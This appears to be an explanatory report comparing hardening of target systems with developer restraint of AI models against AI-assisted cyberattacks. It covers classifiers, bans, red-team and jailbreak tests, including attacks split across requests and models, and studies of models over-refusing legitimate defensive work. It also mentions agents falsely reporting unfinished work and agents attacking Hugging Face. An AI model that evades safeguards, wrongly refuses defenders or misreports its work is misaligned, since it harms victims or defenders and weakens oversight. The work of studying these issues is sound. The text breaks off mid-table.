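# Hardening targets versus restraining models as defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks

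## What are the two strategies, and where does each stop an attack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, misuse or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. Until recently, few people had the skills to find mistakes in code, write programs that exploit them and navigate an unfamiliar network. AI models can now do much of this work. The question of how to respond became a practical one in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders instead. By then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure.

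The two broad strategies are model restraint and hardening. Model restraint is anything a developer does to stop people from using its model for attacks. Hardening means making target systems more difficult to break into, or to misuse once someone is inside.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it protects only machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when attackers first use it, so the maker has had zero days to repair it. An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has already disclosed or fixed but that remains open on systems that have not been updated.

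How far a developer can restrain a model depends on how it released the model. People can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can monitor every request and can withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced, and then run and alter a copy that the developer cannot recall.

Developers usually restrain a closed model in several layers. They train the model to refuse requests that appear harmful. They also run a misuse classifier, a separate program that reads inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks suspected misuse. They ban accounts, and they may offer verified access, which gives vetted security workers fewer restrictions or a stronger model than the public gets. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a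 version in which the company can respond to suspicious activity by blocking an answer, passing the request to a less capable model or escalating the case for enforcement.

Hardening is the older strategy, and most of it is routine work. It consists of installing patches, requiring more than a password at login, such as a hardware key (multi-factor authentication), dividing a network so that entry at one point does not give access to the rest (segmentation), and watching for activity that does not belong there (detection). In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, published in June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave organizations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States five recommendations, which they conceded were not new: expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can access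 which systems, and rehearse for incidents.

### One intrusion, step by step

Security workers describe an intrusion as a chain because most steps depend on the ones before. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven steps, and *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argued that the AI models of mid-2025 already supported all seven. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) calls a stage a "bottleneck" if it poses serious hurdles for the attacker and so gives the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack. On this view, AI makes the most difference when it makes a bottleneck easy to pass.

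Suppose a criminal gang plans to attack a mid-sized hospital with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can demand payment for unlocking them. This kind of attack is common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found ransomware in 48% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025.

Anthropic has published one detailed count of what such gangs ask AI to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is skewed because it includes only attackers who used Claude, got caught by Anthropic, and left enough detail to classify.

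The gang first chooses a target. It wants an organization that might pay and that has machines reachable from the public internet, such as the gateway hospital staff use to log in from home. A model can do much of this research, and QuoIntelligence's *AI Moves Deeper Into the Intrusion Cycle* (2026) describes attackers handing over planning that used to take real manual effort. Restraining the model does little at this stage. A salesman, a journalist or the hospital's own auditor might also ask what software the hospital runs, so refusals would mostly affect innocent people. A developer can still ban accounts it has already linked to known criminals. The hospital's best measure is to give attackers less to find by taking systems off the public internet when they don't need to be there.

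Next, the gang needs a way in. In Verizon's data, attackers first got in through a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, through phishing in 16%, and with stolen or misused credentials in 13%. Phishing is a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or running a harmful program. AI is good at finding vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. Newer models are considerably better. Attackers also want help with the tools they will use later. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 67% had used Claude to develop malware (malicious software).

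The case for restraining models is clearer at this point because few honest people need new ransomware, and Anthropic's most capable models now run with safeguards that block such requests as they arrive. But defenders also search code for flaws all day, so Anthropic sends the more dangerous of these shared tasks through a verified access program. If the gang buys a working password from another criminal, there may be no model to restrain. The hospital can patch an n-day before the gang can use it, but patching doesn't stop a zero-day.

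The gang then tries to break in by running the exploit, entering the password or sending the phishing message. A model can give the message fluent language and a believable persona. A developer can train its model to refuse to write it, but a fraudulent note from the IT department looks much like a real one. Multi-factor authentication is the obvious hardening measure, because a stolen password is then not enough to log in. Patching and authentication can both fail against a zero-day in the gateway itself, and the hospital then depends on noticing the intruder and limiting the damage. In its guidance *Frontier AI* (2026), NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security center, therefore asks organizations to check that they can detect and contain malicious activity as new flaws keep appearing.

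Suppose the gang has taken over a receptionist's account. That account can't encrypt the hospital's systems, so the gang needs to gain an administrator's rights, a step known as privilege escalation. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*, Microsoft has seen attackers use AI to summarize logs and directory structures from unfamiliar systems. Because a system administrator might ask for the same summary, a classifier has to judge the whole session, and Anthropic is developing signals for long sequences of steps that a model carries out autonomously. The hospital can make privilege escalation harder by giving each account only the permissions its owner needs and by patching internal machines as well as internet-facing ones.

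From the first machine, the gang works its way towards the servers that hold patient records, which security workers call lateral movement. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for this, but they scored higher on Anthropic's own 100-point risk scale, averaging 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole group. Fully automated attacks have also happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test coordinated with one another and successfully attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (2026).

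Segmentation is the hardening measure for this step, because separating the reception desk's computer from the records server slows an intruder who is already inside the network. Detection helps only if it is quick, and an alert that someone reads the next morning is worth little. According to figures from the security firm ReliaQuest, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, intruders took an average of 34 minutes to begin moving through a network in 2025, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest took four.

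Restraint also gives developers leverage at this stage that they lack earlier. An attacker who consults a closed model from inside the network needs the account to stay open, whereas malware that a model has already written keeps working after the developer bans the account. Bengio and colleagues note this weakness in experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, since it loses access once the provider suspends the attacker's account.

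Finally, the gang copies the records, encrypts the servers and demands a ransom. Models can help find and gather the data, and 55.9% of the accounts in Anthropic's sample had sought help taking data from compromised machines. Anthropic blocks requests for mass data theft, but by this stage the encryption program may run without a model. The hospital's remaining defenses are to detect large transfers leaving the network, to have kept the records behind a second barrier, and to follow a recovery plan that its staff have practiced.

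### Few developers, millions of targets

A handful of companies can restrain the leading closed models. One decision at Anthropic or OpenAI changes what every user of that company's models can do with them, and it protects potential victims who have never heard of either company. Hardening falls to every hospital, water utility, school and shop with a computer on the internet. A software maker can write one patch for everybody, but each organization still has to apply it, and each also depends on how well others secure their systems. Suppliers and other third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and only 23% of third-party organizations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts.

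The second difference is coverage. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026), drawing on research by the security company Check Point, reports that attackers abuse commercial models, use stolen AI accounts, run open models on their own machines, or buy tools built for crime. A developer can watch for misuse of its own service, including through a stolen account. It cannot monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the main limits of restraint.

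Hardening works whatever tool the attacker uses. A hardware key blocks a login with a stolen password whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model typed it. This matters because AI-assisted attacks have so far mostly been of known kinds. QuoIntelligence finds the underlying methods unchanged from the years before AI. Verizon reports that when attackers used AI to build malware and tools, a median of 55 known malware examples already did the same job. Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Anthropic supplied Verizon with data on attackers' use of AI, so Verizon's evidence is not independent of the 832 accounts. It also largely predates Mythos-class models, which are far better at finding new flaws.

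Restraining models is faster than hardening targets. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Any defenders who relied on those models lost them too. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

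No part of hardening moves that fast. US authorities keep a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which organizations should fix first. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Clearing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions found on third parties' cloud systems took almost eight months. Replacing a system that its maker no longer supports can take years.

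### Where they compete, and where one helps the other

Developers pay for most restraint and everyone else pays for most hardening, so the budgets are largely separate. The two strategies compete when the same money or the same person could go to either. A specialist who understands intrusions well enough to build a misuse classifier could be defending a utility instead, and such people are already scarce. Robbie Mueller of the security vendor ArmorCode told eSecurity Planet that organizations manage to fix only about one in ten of their open vulnerabilities each month. A vendor has reasons to stress the backlog, but Verizon's figures are consistent with his claim.

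Political attention is scarce as well. Ten days after the order against Anthropic's models, senior officials of two US agencies signed the Five Eyes call to patch and prepare. In August more than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asking governments to fund defense for essential services and widen access to defensive AI. Several signatories sell the models or security products that such a program would use. eSecurity Planet noted that the letter came with no financial pledges or binding deadlines.

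The two strategies conflict most sharply over knowledge that both attackers and defenders need. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) pairs attackers' and defenders' uses of AI at successive stages of an attack, and the paired uses are similar. For example, an attacker has a model write an exploit, while a defender has it reproduce the exploit to write and test a patch. A safeguard that blocks the attacker's request can easily block the defender's too. OpenAI accepts that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive tools.

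Yet restraint can also give defenders time to harden their systems. While a developer holds a strong model back, software makers can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This preparation window is short, lasting only until open-weight models reach the same capability. CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes agencies expect advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite developers' efforts to withhold them. Hardening may also make restraint more effective, since an attacker using a closed model needs more help from it to break into a well-defended network, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

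The time gained by restraining models helps only if organizations install the resulting fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as software makers repair what the new models find. To benefit from restraint, the hospital's staff would have to install many urgent updates when they are already behind on the previous ones.

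## How do developers restrain their models, and how well does it work?

Restraining a closed model gives defenders time only if the restraints keep attackers from getting the same help from it. Safeguards meant to stop them include refusals, which are based on a single conversation, and bans, which may be based on weeks of activity.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training starts with a written policy on what the model should and shouldn't help with. The developer then trains the model on examples derived from that policy, some from people and some machine-generated. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual practice. The training affects every conversation, but the model has little information beyond the conversation itself, so it usually can't check a user's claim to have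 permission to test a network.

The wording of a request can have too much influence on whether a model refuses it. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductory text. All three refused one and carried out the other. The researchers recommend judging a request by its technical content (how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm could follow, and how often honest users ask for it) and giving little weight to the stated purpose.

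A misuse classifier adds a separate check, so someone who gets past the model's training still has to get past the classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage classifier. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to anyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. In the first stage, a probe screens all of Fable's traffic by reading its internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works on a request, and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. In the second stage, a separate language model trained for this job examines the exchange, and the results of both stages determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers, giving extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out autonomously.

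Developers can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When a request triggers the classifiers on Fable 5, the first public model of this class, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice (The Hacker News, 2026). This limits the help an attacker can get without cutting them off completely. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 4.8.

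Refusals and classifiers both work poorly against an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. A user might ask how a piece of software works and separately ask for a small utility, and neither request would worry a security professional. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has this weakness, and that a developer also needs controls that assess a user's requests together over time.

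### Monitoring, bans and shared warnings

Account monitoring is meant to find patterns across many sessions that no single exchange reveals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers, be retained for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. The company admitted that the policy is a real drawback with customers.

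Monitoring is still limited to the activity that one provider can connect. Suppose the ransomware gang from the hospital example researches its target through an account with one provider, develops malware through an account with another, and reads stolen system logs with an open-weight model on its own machine. Each provider sees only a part that looks much like ordinary work, and neither sees what the gang does on its own machine. Even a gang that stays with one provider can use several accounts, which the provider has to link before the pattern appears. A patient gang might also take longer than the 30 days.

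If the evidence is strong enough, the developer can close the account. OpenAI combines automated and human review for these decisions and considers how severe the activity is, whether the user has done it before, and what the law requires. A banned user can return with a new or stolen account.

The developer can still share what it learned with others who can use it. It can warn the intended victims, as Anthropic did in the espionage case it reported in November 2025, so that they can look for an intruder they may not have noticed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports before publication. OpenAI works with rival developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit, on a common understanding of how attackers might use AI, which helps each company design safeguards.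 To catch a gang that moves between providers, companies would have to exchange more specific information, such as account details and internet addresses.

### Why hacking is harder to police than most subjects

Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a request. In the first, a user asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which the paper rates as a minimal contribution to an attack. In the second, the user also asks the model to write an exploit for anything it finds, and the contribution becomes meaningful. In the third, the user also wants the model to find exposed targets and run the exploits against them, so the model is doing nearly the whole attack. All three versions open with the same sentence. If a developer blocks the first version, it also blocks every programmer checking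 their own work, but if it waits for the second, its model has already given the attacker a list of flaws.

Anthropic could use a cruder policy for biology than for cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, accepting that this would frustrate researchers. The same policy for anything related to security would disrupt ordinary programming, a large part of what people use these models for.

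Anthropic instead sorts cyber requests into four categories. The first is prohibited work, which helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware and data theft. "High-risk dual use" covers the work clients pay professional testers to do when breaking into their systems, including writing exploits and moving through a network. Whether this work is a crime depends on who is asking and whether they have authorization. A classifier can't establish either, so Fable 5 blocks these requests for everyone. The usual solution for professionals is verified access. "Low-risk dual use" favors defenders, though the company still blocks a large share of it as a precaution. The benign category includes debugging, patching and reading logs.

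Flaw-finding doesn't fit neatly into any of these, and Anthropic has changed which searches it blocks. With Fable 5, it aimed to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive it. The reasoning is that defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't. This distinction is sensible but imperfect, because attackers can also get the source code of open-source software.

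The line also depends on what other developers' models can do. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have rated severe, but one that lets a model find it today rates zero because every scanner already detects it. By this logic, the set of abilities worth withholding shrinks whenever a competitor releases a strong model.

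Anthropic lists fraud, and social engineering that involves no malware, as out of scope for these classifiers. If an attacker asks a model for a message that would trick a receptionist into giving away her password, refusal training or another classifier might therefore have to stop it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer handles a million sessions a day, 1 in 10,000 of them malicious, and its classifier detects 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Each day, the classifier would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones.

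| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The classifier flags about 105 innocent sessions for each malicious one it catches, so less than 1% of flagged sessions are malicious.

Perfect detection would only lower the ratio of false alarms to real ones from 105 to 100, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 11. This is one reason to use two stages, with a first check that takes little compute run on every session and a more careful second check run on whatever the first one flags. If the second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 100 innocent sessions and 90 malicious ones would remain, which a team of people could review. The second check would also miss about five malicious sessions that the first had caught. These figures assume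 that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice a legitimate but aggressive security test may well be flagged by both.

A developer can tolerate more false alarms when the response to each one is mild. Sending 10,000 innocent sessions to a slightly weaker model only inconveniences users, but a developer could not justify banning 10,000 customers to remove 95 attackers. It can therefore set its automatic blocks to trigger easily, but it needs much better evidence for a ban, and gathering that evidence gives the attacker more time.

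Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a small gap in the safeguards is then likely to reach only the harmless requests in that margin. In early data on Fable 5, the weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks as well as false alarms, and it also covers biology, chemistry and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. But if attackers are anywhere near as rare as in the example, nearly all of those users were innocent.

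### What testing has found

The refusal figures in Anthropic's September 2026 system card come from a test with the extra safeguards switched off, so they measure the effect of training alone. The company gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate security requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Each model worked as a coding agent and received every request ten times.

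| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Training alone therefore let through roughly one malicious request in ten, or one in six for Opus 5. With only 61 prompts in each set, a gap of half a point is too small to be meaningful, but the larger gaps suggest a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and completed the most legitimate ones. Anthropic saw a similar pattern with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

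Results are much better with the classifiers on. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber exchanges, and Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on its hacking evaluations. However, nobody in those hacking evaluations tried to evade the safeguards, as real attackers would.

People keep finding ways to get models to do what their safeguards should prevent, which the industry calls jailbreaking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and said that more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. CyberScoop pointed out at the time that Anthropic's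 claim covered only universal jailbreaks, and that the company hadn't said whether testers had found partial ones.

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to use Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from the model alone. In ten sessions its testers got useful material by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable. That is plausible for old, well-documented flaws, but it is still only an expectation, and the four sessions show that splitting an attack across tasks and models can work. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and obtained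 nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by a third firm, Gray Swan, extracted useful information on 2 of 200 questions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that every system tested could be bypassed in some way. According to the UK government, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but that figure comes from tests of biological misuse. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours.

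Six hours at AISI and 74 hours at Trajectory Labs don't make a fair comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the testers had different skills and goals, and "hacking tips" are much easier to get than a working exploit. AISI's testers are also professionals, so most criminals would need longer. But only one criminal has to succeed, since others can then copy or buy the technique. Even a few weeks of work is worthwhile for a gang that expects a large ransom.

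### Eighteen days between "not strong enough" and general release

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company was still withholding models like Mythos Preview from the public because no company, Anthropic included, had developed safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such models and potentially causing severe harm. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that the company had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to a public release in under three months, and the May statement came 18 days before the release.

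The protection around the underlying model had changed, but the model had not become less capable, since Mythos 5 came out the same day with its cyber safeguards lifted for selected defenders. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It extended its classifiers beyond exploits to other parts of an attack, and made the safety margin much wider than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's teams, the US government, AISI and private firms tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

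Anthropic also became more specific about what "strong enough" meant. At launch it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. This goal is more modest than the May statement implied. It also depends heavily on monitoring, which outsiders can't easily test because they would need to see the company's traffic.

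The safeguards faced a public test within three days. Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of this and issued the order that took both models offline. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, which suggests the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

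Anthropic has since tried to restore some of the lost usefulness. Fable 5.1, released in September, blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5. It resisted an automated attacker about as well, even though the attacker could make 400 attempts per task and return to an earlier step whenever the safeguards stopped it. It still blocks more harmless work than Opus 5. In November, Anthropic kept the same arrangement, with a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for organizations that pass vetting (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

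### What a count of bans leaves out

Developers also publish figures on the misuse they have stopped. The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study average about 16 a week, which is a minimum because the study didn't cover every ban. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes scams and influence operations as well as hacking. These figures shouldn't be added or compared, because a single network can run many accounts.

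Neither number shows how many attacks the companies prevented. One attacker may account for a dozen bans by repeatedly opening new accounts, and another may get the malware they wanted before being banned. Some banned users would never have managed a successful attack, while others presumably carried on with another provider or an open-weight model.

The count can also rise for opposite reasons. If Anthropic bans twice as many accounts next year, it may have improved its detection, or twice as many criminals may have signed up. The safeguards' clearest successes may not be counted at all, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal, or whom the safeguards deter from trying, may leave no account to ban. To estimate how many attacks it had prevented, a developer would need to know how far each operation had got before the ban and whether the intended victims were breached anyway.

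## Can defenders get capabilities that attackers are refused?

Safeguards that block attackers also block some defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Scale AI, measures how often this happens. It analyzes 2,390 requests to AI models from students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake.

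### Refusals in a student competition

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Overall, they refused 12.2% of requests. Refusals included deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to act on. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and the open-weight Llama (6.6%).

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused some of the most important work: 43.8% of requests about hardening systems, 34.3% about analyzing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that seldom requires an attacker's vocabulary.

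The models refused students more often when they said they were authorized. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% for requests without one. When the researchers resubmitted the refused requests without these phrases, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign because attackers so often pretend to be authorized.

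This result is less certain than the others. A model's answers vary, so some refused requests might have succeeded on a second try with the same wording. The models refused half of the requests that had both a suspicious word and a claim of authorization, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests. The 2.72 ratio is also uncertain because it compares different requests, and the ones that mention exploits may have asked for riskier things.

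The models' refusals depended on more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of suspicious words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused whatever resembled a harmful request, and a defender's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart looks much like an attacker's.

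Newer models are better trained, and Anthropic's now complete almost all legitimate security requests when the classifiers are off. But the public models run with the classifiers on, and these still block some harmless work. This may affect automated defenders most. A person can rephrase a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may stop halfway through securing a system and still report the job as finished.

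### Refusals during real attacks

A writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain how a captured worm stole login tokens. The worm was searching for Claude Code's own files. Claude Code refused, and the refusal message linked to Anthropic's application form for security professionals.

In July 2026, while Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff wanted a model to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack commands and exploit code, to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. Hugging Face's later technical report identified the models as Anthropic's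 Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no credentials from the logs had to leave the company's systems. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. This advice serves its business of sharing open models, but it also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

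The evidence from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is thinner. In October, attackers broke into an older system behind its online console, where some customers stored their keys for AI services. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) quotes the company's statement linking the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", an attempt to copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says the response showed that companies without verified access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves. That is the reporters' conclusion. The remarks they attribute to OpenCode's cofounder, Dax Raad, are about the attack's pace: the intruders kept trying for 48 hours, and his team had to keep defensive AI agents running around the clock.

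### Judging what a request would do

One way to reduce these mistakes is to judge requests by their likely effects rather than their wording. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, developed a framework for this with cybersecurity practitioners. They collected requests that looked alike but seemed to deserve different answers, then adjusted their criteria until they could separate those requests.

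The framework weighs offensive risk against defensive benefit. Risk depends on how much of an attack the model would carry out and how much harm the attack could do. Benefit depends on how much the answer could improve someone's security and how often legitimate users make such requests. Technical complexity, meaning the expertise in the answer, also counts toward both, because expertise can help both an unskilled criminal and a hospital with no security specialist.

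For example, a user gives a model the credentials for a company's cloud storage and asks it to find and copy every file that seems to contain passwords, then erase the activity logs. The experts judged that the model would be doing a meaningful part of an attack with moderate potential harm, and that the work needed low to moderate skill. An auditor might do something similar, but legitimate users rarely ask for this and the defensive benefit is limited. These judgments don't change if the user claims to be an auditor.

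Linder and colleagues estimate harm for each answer separately but add up the benefit across everyone who asks. A developer using the framework might therefore allow a slightly risky request that thousands of programmers make every day and refuse an equally risky one that few honest people make. The researchers leave the exact threshold to each developer. They also describe the framework as structured expert judgment, so two developers could apply it carefully and still disagree.

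The framework would probably have allowed Hugging Face's request, because explaining attack commands to someone who already has them contributes little to an attack, and it was very useful to the victim here. The framework is less helpful with exploits, which professional testers and criminals may request in identical terms. Because it doesn't consider stated purpose, by design, both groups get the same answer. To help the testers and refuse the criminals, the developer has to know who is asking.

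### Verifying who is asking

Anthropic chose the first users itself. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and run simulated attacks on their systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Members agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

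Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, and that each organization had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

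In August Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5's work to customers who could not use the model directly. Business customers can have it scan code they own through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. A person has to approve each patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. A user who can only start a scan can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also announced that security vendors would build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

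Security professionals who need to work with a model directly can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it had a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It now includes Mythos and has three levels, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
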